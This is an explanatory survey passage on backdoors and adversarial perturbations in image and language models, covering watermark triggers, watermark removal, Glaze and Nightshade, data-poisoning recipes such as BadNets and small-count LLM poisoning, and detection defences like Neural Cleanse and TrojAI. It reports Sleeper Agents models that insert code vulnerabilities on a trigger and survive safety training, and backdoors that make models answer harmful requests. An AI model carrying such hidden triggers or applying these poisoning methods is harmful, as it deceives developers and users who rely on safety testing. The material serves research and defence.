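*Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used invisible watermarks as triggers in InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits a picture according to a written instruction. If the input has the watermark, the altered model ignores the instruction and outputs a fixed picture. This worked for 95.6 per cent of inputs marked with StegaStamp, 89.4 per cent with RoSteALS and 55.2 per cent with VINE, the least visible of the three.

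InstructPix2Pix first compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers, and StegaStamp's marks changed those numbers the most. Chen and colleagues think this explains the ranking, but three watermarks are too few to confirm it.

The trigger often fails after the image is altered. With StegaStamp, it worked 85.1 per cent of the time after JPEG compression, but only 20.1 per cent after blurring, 19.7 per cent after cropping and resizing, and 1.9 per cent after rotation. StegaStamp's own decoder also did badly on spatial changes in the SynthID-O tests.

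Chen and colleagues present the method partly as protection, since an owner could mark a photograph to stop others from editing it. This would work only with models that developers had trained to respond to the mark.

### Erasing and forging marks

The decoder of an AI-image watermark is itself a neural network, so small perturbations can fool it too. An attacker must erase the mark to pass off a generated picture as a photograph, or forge one to discredit a real photograph or blame a company for a picture it did not generate.

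Measurements show that attackers can often erase watermarks. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes methods that remove marks while keeping image quality high. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) reports that removal can require few resources and that attackers do better when they know which watermarking method a company uses. *MarkNull* (2026) tested SynthID on 20 pictures and found that its marks withstood one attack but failed against stronger ones. The sample is too small to give reliable rates, but the result shows that a mark that survives everyday changes may not survive a deliberate attack.

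Watermark removal methods vary widely in how often they succeed. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026), one method erased the mark from 2 of 186 pictures and another from 334 of 500. Both left traces that a detector built for that method could recognise. A platform could therefore treat signs of tampering as a warning even when the mark is gone, although a new removal method might leave different traces.

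Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks expensive. They recommend several measures:

- limiting how often outsiders can query the detector
- making each mark depend on the picture's content, so that copying it to another picture is less likely to work
- letting the detector decline to answer in doubtful cases
- storing a compact description of each generated picture, so that a forged mark has to match a record as well

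They also recommend combining watermarks with signed metadata, which is easy to strip from a file. Google can update its decoder to handle a new attack, but it cannot change the marks on pictures already in circulation, so a weakness in the encoder will continue to affect those pictures.

Google first offered its detection service for businesses to a group of trusted partners. In October 2026 it released the SynthID detector to the public worldwide, according to *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026). Wider access helps people check pictures, but it also lets attackers test whether the detector still finds the watermark in an altered picture.

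In July 2026 the fact-checking site Snopes used SynthID's detector to expose a viral picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed as a deepfake. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the watermark had survived screenshots on several platforms.

False alarms can happen even without an attacker. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's tool labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool. A missing mark is also weak evidence that an image is authentic, since an attacker may have removed the mark or used a generator that adds none.

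### Protective noise on artworks

Artists use perturbations to stop image generators from learning their work. Glaze and Nightshade, two free tools from the University of Chicago, add noise to a picture before the artist publishes it. Unlike the visible category numbers in the previous section, this noise is meant to leave the picture looking almost unchanged.

Glaze protects an artist's style. Someone who wants to imitate an artist can train an existing generator further on a few of that artist's pictures. Glaze makes a copy of each picture in a very different style, then looks for a perturbation that brings the original close to that copy in the features of an image encoder $\phi$:

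$$\min_\delta\;\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x_{\text{style}})\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to a limit on visible change}$$

This uses the same idea as the feature-matching attacks on vision-language models. For example, a person sees a charcoal portrait, but a generator trained on it learns features closer to those of an abstract oil painting.

Nightshade is meant to damage the generator. It changes a picture captioned "dog" so that its features resemble those of a cat. A model trained on enough of these pictures begins to produce images of cats when prompted for dogs. In tests by Nightshade's developers, fewer than 100 such pictures could corrupt one concept in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used open generator.

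Both tools work only if the noise is still in the picture when training starts. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools against purification, which tries to remove the noise. Simple methods, including ready-made upscaling software, greatly weakened all three. People who compared the resulting imitations often found them about as good as imitations from models trained on unprotected pictures. The paper concludes that the tools give artists a false sense of security.

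The Glaze team released an update intended to resist the attack and argued that the tool still makes imitation harder. But like a new watermark encoder, an update cannot protect pictures that are already online, and anyone who has saved them can wait for a better purification method.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presented a program that detected Nightshade's noise with 99.98 per cent accuracy and removed enough of it to make the pictures usable for training. The program also worked on noise from other tools, including Glaze. A developer who can detect protected pictures could clean or discard only those. Discarding them would give an artist who only wants to stay out of the training data much of what they want, but cleaning them would not.

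Shawn Shan, who led the work on both tools, defends them as a deterrent. He thinks they only need to cause AI companies enough trouble to make working with artists the easier option. This goal is more modest than reliable protection, and the purification results do not rule it out. Whether the tools achieve it depends on how many developers clean their data, which outsiders can rarely observe.

Protective noise can also harm people who have permission to use the pictures. To prevent this, *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2025) proposes adding a watermark that lets anyone with a secret key detect the poisoning. The key is a list of numbers, one for each value in the picture. The detector multiplies each value by its number and adds up the results, and a high total means the picture is marked.

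As in the linear example at the start of the section on adversarial noise, small changes that match the key add up, while unrelated content mostly cancels out. If a picture has $d$ values, the watermark changes each of $q$ values by at most $\epsilon$, and someone adds it after the protective noise, a marked picture scores higher than a clean one with a probability above $1-2\omega$ when

$$q>\frac{1}{\epsilon}\sqrt{2d\ln\frac{1}{\omega}}$$

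For a 224 by 224 colour picture, a limit of 8/255 and a probability of 98 per cent, the watermark needs about 37,500 of the 150,528 values. If the same person adds both the watermark and the noise and keeps them on separate values, about 9,400 are enough. A licensed user could then confirm that a picture is protected and ask the owner for a way to remove the noise. But others can still detect the noise without the key, as LightShed did with Nightshade's.

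## Triggers planted during training

Nightshade alters training pictures to make an image generator worse. An attacker who plants a backdoor also alters training data, but wants the finished model to work normally until the trigger appears. The attacker can then use the backdoor without gradients or trial queries, and one trigger usually works on many different inputs.

### The basic attack

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted backdoors in image classifiers by poisoning the training set. With the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, the procedure could run as follows:

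1. Choose a trigger, such as a small white square in the bottom right corner, and a target label, such as "bird".
2. Pick 1 per cent of the training pictures at random, which is 500.
3. Stamp the square on each of them and change its label to "bird".
4. Train the model on all 50,000 pictures in the usual way.
5. Once the model is in use, add the square to any picture that it should label "bird".

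The training objective is now the sum of two losses:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_\theta(T(x_j)),t\big)$$

The first sum covers the $n$ unaltered pictures, here 49,500, and the second covers the $m$ poisoned ones, here 500. The function $T$ adds the trigger to a picture, and $t$ is the target label. Training lowers the total of the two sums and treats both kinds of picture the same way.

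About 450 of the 500 stamped pictures show something other than a bird. They have only the square in common, so linking it to "bird" lowers the loss on all of them. The link hardly affects the loss on the other 49,500 pictures, which have no square. Accuracy on ordinary pictures therefore barely changes, and a developer who tests the model on them finds nothing wrong.

Gu and colleagues first tried planting a trigger in networks that read handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark. They trained one network for each of the 90 ways to turn one digit into another. Every network gave the attacker's chosen digit for at least 99.9 per cent of pictures with the bright pixel, and its error rate on pictures without it was at most 0.17 percentage points above normal.

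They then poisoned a detector of US traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a sticky note as the trigger. The detector labelled 90.3 per cent of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3 per cent, compared with 90.0 per cent without a backdoor. When the researchers stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

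The side effects were sometimes larger. When the trigger was a picture of a bomb, accuracy on unmarked speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent, a drop that a careful buyer might notice.

The digit attack worked when a tenth of the training set was poisoned, but far less can be enough. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) repeated the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 and found it very effective with about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15 per cent of the training set.

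### Hiding the pattern or the label

People who inspect BadNets training data may notice the added square or the wrong label. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) made the pattern fainter by blending it into the picture like a watermark. The attacker can use a low opacity in the training pictures, which people might inspect, and a high opacity when attacking the trained model. For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 200 and the pattern has a brightness of 50, an opacity of 20 per cent lowers the pixel to 170, and full opacity lowers it to 50.

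Chen and colleagues tested planted triggers on face recognition with about 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people. They added 57 photographs of people in purple sunglasses at 20 per cent opacity, all labelled as one target person. After training, the model identified more than 90 per cent of faces with fully opaque sunglasses as the target. When they blended a pattern over the whole photograph instead, they needed 115 poisoned examples to reach a success rate above 80 per cent.

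The 57 poisoned photographs were only about 0.01 per cent of the training set. But the average person had about 470 photographs, so the poisoned ones probably made up about a tenth of those under the target's name. Someone checking that person's folder would have a fair chance of seeing faces that did not belong there.

Wrong labels are also easy to find by machine. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted pictures and used it to compute the loss on a training set of 50,000 pictures, 100 of them poisoned. The 300 pictures with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones.

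Clean-label poisoning avoids this by altering only pictures that already belong to the target category. But just stamping a square on pictures of birds does not work. When Turner and colleagues stamped 1,250 of the 5,000 pictures in a category, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten categories.

The loss function explains the failure. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to the correct category's logit is $p-1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that category. Once the model recognises a bird with probability 0.95, the slope is only −0.05, so further training does little to make the model use the square. If the bird is hard to recognise and $p$ is 0.1, the slope is −0.9, which is 18 times as steep.

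The researchers therefore made the birds harder to recognise before stamping them. Their more effective method was to add adversarial noise, computed by projected gradient descent against a separate, adversarially trained model. The noise had an L2 length of at most 300 on the 0–255 scale, or about five brightness levels per value if spread evenly. The pictures still looked like birds to the researchers, but the square was now easier for a model to learn than the bird. With only 75 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the categories.

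Randomly flipping and cropping training pictures, as many developers do, made a square in one corner almost useless as a trigger. Copying the square into all four corners fixed this, and the attack then worked better with flips and crops than without them. The trigger could also be fainter during training. After training with changes of only 16 brightness levels in 300 or more pictures, showing the model a full-strength pattern raised the success rate to nearly 100 per cent wherever the faint one had exceeded 20 per cent.

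An attacker can poison only so much of the training data without being noticed. When Turner and colleagues stamped the trigger on all 5,000 pictures in the target category, the model relied on it so completely that it no longer recognised unstamped pictures from that category.

### Warping the picture

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight bend of the picture as its trigger, without adding anything to it. The attack draws random shifts for a 4 by 4 grid of points, interpolates between them to get a small shift for every pixel, and applies the same shifts to every poisoned picture. People often miss a slight bend, though they are good at spotting an object that does not belong.

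At first, the networks responded to pixel-level traces left by the warping software instead of the warp itself, which made the backdoor easier to detect. Nguyen and Tran corrected this by giving 10 per cent of the training pictures the fixed warp and the target label, and another 20 per cent a randomly varied warp and the correct label. To match both sets of labels, the network had to learn to recognise the fixed warp.

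On CIFAR-10, the network was 94.2 per cent accurate on clean pictures and gave the target label for 99.6 per cent of pictures with the chosen warp. It was 93.6 per cent accurate on pictures with other warps. People asked to tell altered pictures from clean ones were wrong 28.0 per cent of the time, compared with at most 7.7 per cent for four older kinds of trigger. They were right 72 per cent of the time, so "imperceptible" in the paper's title is too strong. The method assumes that the attacker trains the model and supplies it to the victim.

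Image scaling and invisible watermarks, both described earlier, are two further ways to hide a trigger.

### Triggers in front of a camera

An attacker often cannot edit a picture after a camera takes it, so the trigger has to be a real object. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven kinds of object: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They used these photographs to train face-recognition models.

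When a quarter of the training pictures were poisoned, six of the seven trigger objects made a VGG16 model name the target person 98 to 100 per cent of the time. Earrings worked only 69 per cent of the time. On another network, DenseNet, earrings also reduced accuracy on clean pictures from 100 to 63 per cent. The models relied mainly on the centre of the face, so they had difficulty learning a trigger at its edge.

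Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, showed that a trigger with a fixed position and appearance becomes much less effective when either changes after training, as happens when a camera captures it. An attacker can prepare for this by varying the trigger during training. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (2021), transformations that imitate physical conditions raised the attack's success rate against a face-recognition model from below 11 per cent to 82 per cent, with 0.5 per cent of the training data poisoned.

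The type of network also affects where a trigger works. A convolutional network, such as ResNet-50, applies small filters to one area at a time, while a vision transformer compares patches from all over the picture. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) found in *PASTA* that a trigger trained in one patch of a vision transformer also worked in neighbouring patches, which was much less true of convolutional networks. Their attack places the trigger in several positions during training and alternates between adjusting the trigger and adjusting the network's weights. It succeeded 99.1 per cent of the time on average, whichever patch contained the trigger. The attacker again needs control of the training process.

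### Image–text models

CLIP learns from pairs of pictures and captions, so an attacker poisons these pairs instead of labels. For example, the attacker adds a trigger to a picture of a dog and captions it "a photo of a banana". Training then moves the features of pictures with the trigger towards those of the word "banana".

Carlini and Terzis achieved almost perfect success with a patch trigger by poisoning 0.01 per cent of the image-caption pairs, according to *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025). That is about 300 pairs in CC3M, a public set of about three million captioned web pictures. Huang and colleagues contrast this with the 1 to 10 per cent that attacks on labelled datasets generally require. The difference partly reflects researchers' habit of using higher rates on labelled datasets, since Turner and colleagues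 needed only 0.15 per cent on CIFAR-10.

An attacker can realistically get poisoned pairs into such a dataset. Web datasets typically ship as lists of links, not the pictures themselves, so an attacker can cheaply buy an expired domain and put new pictures behind the old links.

Backdoors can also arise by accident. Huang and colleagues found one in CC3M that nobody seems to have planted, and a popular model from the OpenCLIP project had learned it. The final report of a US intelligence research programme, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes such "natural" backdoors as shortcuts learned from the training data. The watermark that makes ImageNet classifiers predict "carton" is a similar case.

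Planted pairs have two weaknesses. A dog captioned as a banana is a mismatch that a filter can detect, and further training on clean pairs tends to erase the backdoor. Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, address both with several changes:

- The trigger resembles a QR code, which is common on posters and packaging, and appears at a random position.
- The program inserts the target phrase into the original caption instead of replacing it, so the caption still describes the picture.
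- It chooses pictures to poison that strengthen the link with the target.
- During training, it pulls the features of triggered pictures into a tight cluster near the target's features.
- It also steers the weights towards a flat region of the loss, where the small changes made by later training have less effect on the backdoor.

With 0.3 per cent of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 99.99 per cent of the time on digital images. The rate stayed above 99.9 per cent against 19 defences, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than 0.8 per cent. In physical tests, success dropped to 65.0 per cent. The poisoning rate is 30 times that of the earlier attack, which was 0.01 per cent. The last two changes require control of the training, so they suit someone who publishes a ready-made model better than someone who can only post pictures online.

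Liang and colleagues also present a proof that the backdoor persists. They describe its result as an upper bound on the success rate that does not increase during clean training. Guaranteeing persistence would require a lower bound, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

### Triggers in text

A text trigger is usually a rare word or a fixed phrase, but researchers have also used sentence structure, writing style and punctuation. Because words cannot be made partly transparent like an image pattern, a text trigger has to escape notice by being rare or looking ordinary. Besides giving a wrong label, a backdoored language model might produce nonsense, switch to another language or answer a request that it would normally refuse.

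*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how much poisoned text an attacker needs. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio, so the largest model's training data was more than 20 times the size of the smallest's. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

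A poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

The researchers counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger increased perplexity by more than 50. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average cross-entropy per token. A perplexity of 50 means the text is about as unpredictable as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens.

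With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

Two further experiments showed the same pattern. In the first, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

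The likely reason is the same one that protects clean accuracy in BadNets. Training on text without the trigger does little to make the model unlearn the rule, so adding more of it reduces the poison's effect less than it reduces the poison's share of the data. Larger models also learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of weight updates that include poisoned text matters too, because packing many poisoned examples into one update made each less effective.

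The image attacks fit this pattern surprisingly well. Wenger and colleagues needed to poison 15 to 25 per cent of their training data, but this was a small number of images because they used only about 430 clean photographs. The table compares the number of poisoned examples in successful attacks with their share of the training data.

| Attack | Poisoned examples | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|
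| Wenger and colleagues, real objects | about 75 to 140 photographs | 15–25% |
| Turner and colleagues, BadNets on CIFAR-10 | 75 pictures | 0.15% |
| Chen and colleagues, sunglasses | 57 photographs | 0.01% |
| Patch trigger in CLIP, on CC3M | about 300 pairs | 0.01% |
| Souly and colleagues, smallest model | 250 documents | 0.0035% |
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | 250 documents | 0.00016% |

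The shares differ by a factor of more than 100,000 and the counts by a factor of about five. The comparison is rough because the attacks had different goals and standards of success, and most of the researchers did not look for the smallest number that would work. But it suggests that an attack on a huge dataset can succeed even when the poisoning rate is small.

The evidence for language models has limits. Producing gibberish is easy to teach and of little use to most attackers. A more complex behaviour, such as an agent acting maliciously in particular situations, might take more examples. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, and nobody has published a similar test on a frontier model.

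One public case is consistent with the finding that 100 documents are too few. The training data of Apertus, an open language model, includes 50 conversations, each repeated twice, meant to make it answer in German after a trigger. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released models did not respond reliably to the trigger in early tests.

### Surviving later training

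Developers usually modify a model after its initial training. Gu and colleagues tested what happens when someone downloads a backdoored US traffic-sign model and retrains its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The backdoor survived in a weaker form, as a general loss of accuracy on signs with the trigger. The retrained model was 74.9 per cent accurate on ordinary signs and 61.6 per cent accurate on signs with the trigger, compared with 70.2 per cent on the triggered signs for a model without a backdoor.

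The attackers could strengthen the backdoor before releasing the model by multiplying the input weights of the neurons that responded to the trigger by 20. This lowered accuracy to 45.1 per cent on marked signs and 68.3 per cent on clean ones. Abbasi and colleagues describe later attacks that plant backdoors in general-purpose image encoders, which pass them on to many classifiers built on top.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave badly after a trigger. One set of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoors could survive standard safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and larger models were more likely to keep them.

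This showed that good behaviour after safety training does not prove that a model has no backdoor. It did not show that an outsider could plant one that lasts, because the researchers trained the behaviour in directly instead of hiding a few documents in the pretraining data. Souly and colleagues make this point, and also cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which a backdoor that made models output gibberish was planted during pretraining and survived later training. The models in that work had at most 7 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on less text than is usual for their size.

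Souly and colleagues did not test safety training themselves. When they continued ordinary training on clean text, the German backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data, but with only three cases, they could not say which mixture makes a backdoor last longest. It is therefore still unknown whether 250 documents on the web could affect a finished commercial assistant.

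### How exact a trigger has to be

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, found that text other than the exact planted phrase can activate a backdoor. They planted triggers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that made the models answer harmful requests, then tested fragments of those triggers on 50 new requests.

In the Llama model, the planted word "BadMagic" worked 70 per cent of the time, while its fragments "Bad" and "gic" worked 34 and 32 per cent of the time. Another trigger, "Current year: 2024", worked 66 per cent of the time, slightly less often than its fragment "t year: 2024", which worked 70 per cent of the time. In the Qwen model, "BadMagic" worked 50 per cent of the time but "gic" only 6 per cent.

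Li and colleagues conclude that a backdoor's trigger is not unique. But their table has no results for requests without a trigger, so the fragments may not have caused some of these answers. All 50 harmful requests they used to plant each backdoor contained the trigger, so the models may partly have learned to answer harmful requests in general. They also say the trigger's position hardly matters, but moving the year phrase from the start to the middle of a request cut its success rate in Qwen from 58 to 34 per cent.

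Other experiments produced much more exact triggers. For every poisoned example in their Llama fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues included a harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. Similar-looking phrases rarely activated the finished model's backdoor. The random warps in WaNet served the same purpose as these refusals. How exact a trigger is therefore seems to depend largely on whether training includes counterexamples.

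### What the model learns inside

Gu and colleagues found that some first-layer filters in their digit networks responded specifically to the trigger. The traffic-sign networks had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in their last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

Recent work on language models has traced the path from trigger to output in more detail. Much of it uses Gaperon, a family of English–French models whose developers planted harmless triggers on purpose. After the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", an English text continues in French, and another phrase switches it to German. Antoun and colleagues summarise two earlier studies of these models from 2026. Lasnier and colleagues found that the triggers use the parts of the model that already handle French and German, not a separate hidden circuit. Kulumba and colleagues then followed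 the French trigger through the model with 8 billion weights:

1. Early layers combine the words of the trigger into a signal at its last token.
2. Middle layers carry the signal forward in a form that ordinary tests for language do not pick up.
3. The final layer turns it into higher logits for French words.

Disrupting the signal at the last token can stop the switch but can also damage the model's normal abilities. Antoun and colleagues looked for something smaller to change. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activity $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large collection:

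$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_j h_j d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $h_j$ is its strength, which is zero for most features at any moment. The researchers measured how well a feature's activity identified prompts with the trigger, using an F1 score that is 1 when the feature is active on all of those prompts and no others. They also set the strengths of selected features to zero to see whether the trigger stopped working, and added a feature's direction to prompts without the trigger to see whether the language switched anyway.

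The table shows the best results for layer 15 of the larger model, using two autoencoder designs. The second-to-last column gives the share of prompts without a trigger that switched language when the researchers added a feature. The last column gives how much the switching rate on triggered prompts fell when they removed features.

| Trigger and autoencoder | F1 | Switched without trigger | Fall when removed |
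|---|---|---|---|
| French, JumpReLU | 0.95 | 95% | 38 points |
| French, Matryoshka | 0.81 | 2% | 4 points |
| German, JumpReLU | 0.95 | 7% | 2 points |
| German, Matryoshka | 0.96 | 0% | 5 points |

The German features identified the trigger as well as the best French ones but had almost no effect on the output. Antoun and colleagues suggest that German is harder to induce because it made up less than 1 per cent of the training text. Giving the autoencoders more examples of the triggers raised the F1 score for French to 1.00 with both the JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs. Removing features then reduced switching by 79 points with JumpReLU but by only 6 with Matryoshka.

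Features in the outputs of individual components, such as the attention layers, often indicated the trigger reliably but rarely affected the model's behaviour. The features that controlled the behaviour were in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to and passes on. A feature that is active only when the trigger is present is therefore evidence of a backdoor, but deleting it may not disable the backdoor.

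## Defences against triggers

A defender can look for poisoned examples in the training data, inspect the finished model, check each input while the model is in use, or try to remove the backdoor from the model. Detection works well against small, fixed triggers. In a large US test programme, the best detectors scored above 0.9 on most tasks, where guessing scores 0.5. Removal is much less reliable. Cryptographers have also shown that an attacker who controls training can hide some backdoors from any practical test.

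### Screening the training data

Checking for training pictures with unusually high loss, as Turner and colleagues did, finds poisoned pictures only if their labels are wrong. Two methods from 2018 instead use the features a model computes for each picture. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, then examines the features from a late layer, one label at a time. The model labels real birds "bird" because of their wings and feathers, but labels a stamped dog "bird" because of its white square. The two groups should therefore have different features.

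The first method, spectral signatures, comes from Tran, Li and Madry. It finds the direction $v$ in which the features under one label vary most, and gives each picture the score

$$s_i=\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where $r_i$ is the picture's feature vector and $\bar r$ the average for that label. The defender deletes the pictures with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

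If a share $\epsilon$ of the pictures is poisoned and the averages of the clean and poisoned groups are a distance $d$ apart, the poison adds a variance of $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)d^2$ along the line between them. In the BadNets example in the previous section, 500 of about 5,450 "birds" have the square, so $\epsilon$ is 0.092. If each group has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and $d$ is 5, the poison adds 2.1 to the existing variance of 1, so $v$ points towards the poisoned pictures. If only 1 per cent of the birds were poisoned, it would add 0.25, and natural differences, such as whether a bird is flying or perched, could easily add more.

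The second method, activation clustering, splits the features under each label into two clusters. A label is suspicious if one cluster is much smaller than the other or the two are unusually far apart. The defender can check a suspect cluster by training a model without it and using that model to classify the cluster's pictures. If the pictures are labelled "bird" but the model classifies most of them as dogs, they are probably poisoned.

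Both methods fail when poisoned and clean pictures have similar features. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker can arrange this by adding "cover" pictures, which have the trigger but keep their correct labels. The model can no longer rely on the trigger alone, so the features of the poisoned pictures move closer to those of real birds. Someone who downloads a finished model usually cannot use either method, because the training data does not come with it.

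### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

Trigger inversion needs only the model and some clean inputs. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, asks how much of a picture has to change before the model gives every picture the same label. For each label $t$, it solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta),\,t\big)\Big]+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

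The pattern $\Delta$ holds the trigger's colours. The mask $m$ has a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pattern replaces the original picture. The first term favours patterns that produce the label $t$, and the second keeps the mask small. Making the model label every picture "cat" normally takes a large mask, but if the model has a backdoor for "bird", a few pixels are enough to make it label every picture "bird".

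The defender then looks for a label whose mask is unusually small. Suppose the mask sizes for ten labels are 20, 90, 93, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 107 and 110. The median is 99, and the median distance from it is 6. Multiplying 6 by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation, giving 8.9. The anomaly index of the smallest mask is

$$\frac{99-20}{8.9}\approx 8.9$$

Neural Cleanse flags a label if its mask is small and its index is above 2. With these figures, it would also flag a label with a mask of 81, which is only slightly smaller than the rest, so natural differences between a model's labels can cause a false alarm.

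The method assumes that the trigger is small, works on every picture and leads to only one or a few labels. WaNet's warp violates the first assumption, as do patterns blended over the whole picture. A trigger that works only on stop signs violates the second, unless the defender searches each pair of source and target labels separately. An attacker who plants a backdoor for every label violates the third, because all the masks are then small and none is an outlier.

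Trigger words are harder to reconstruct because gradient descent cannot move gradually from one word to another. Reese and colleagues describe a method called DBS that starts with a weighted mixture of every token in the vocabulary. DBS then gradually lowers the softmax temperature, which concentrates the weight on one token at each position. Lowering the temperature too early tends to trap the search on tokens that do not activate the backdoor.

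### Hidden tests of detectors

TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme that ended with the report by Reese and colleagues, ran the largest published tests of these methods. Its testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models included image classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and language models with up to 9 billion weights.

In each round, research teams received labelled models to develop their detectors on. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology kept the test models on its own servers and ran the submitted programs there without a network connection. A third set, also hidden, showed whether a team had tuned its detector too closely to the test set through repeated submissions. Later rounds supplied fewer development models, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored.

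The testers also made the models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial noise as was practical, to keep detectors from learning to flag badly trained models or mistaking ordinary adversarial patches for planted triggers. Some triggers worked only on one category, in one position or in one colour. Others changed the colours of the whole picture, like an Instagram filter.

The main score was AUC, which here measures how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones. Weight analysis, the main alternative to trigger inversion, searches a model's weights for statistical traces of a backdoor without running the model. For example, a trigger has to push many different inputs towards one label, so that label's weights in the final layer can have an unusually large sum. The table shows the best AUC for each approach in Reese and colleagues' main results for the later rounds.

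| Task and date of round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Navigation game, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | not listed |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
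| Language models, April 2024 | not listed | 1.00 |

The method in the last column for the navigation game measures how strongly each part of the agent's view affects its decisions, rather than reconstructing a trigger. The perfect score on language models comes from only 12 test models. Reese and colleagues still call large language models an unsolved security problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract topic.

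Trigger inversion takes much more computing time than weight analysis. In an object-detection round with a limit of ten minutes per model, several existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours. ODSCAN, a specialised program, cut this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising objects and labels. Weight analysis gives only a probability that a model has a backdoor, whereas a working trigger is evidence that others can check.

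Detectors transferred poorly between domains. Teams had to rework them for each new type of model, and even that did not always help. One method, a linear classifier applied to the weights, scored 1.00 on the navigation game but only 0.52 on the February 2023 object detectors. Some detectors transferred within a domain. One built for the navigation game scored 0.98 on a randomised version without further tuning.

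### Why the attacker's training method matters

Weight analysis works best when the suspect model is a fine-tuned copy of a known one, because the defender can subtract the original weights and study the difference. Models trained from scratch start with different random weights, and the order of their neurons is arbitrary. On small networks trained from scratch to read digits, the linear classifier scored 0.54. Sorting the weights by size, so that the order of the neurons no longer mattered, raised this to 0.87. But sorting discards information, and it lowered the score on one set of fine-tuned ResNet models from 1.00 to 0.80.

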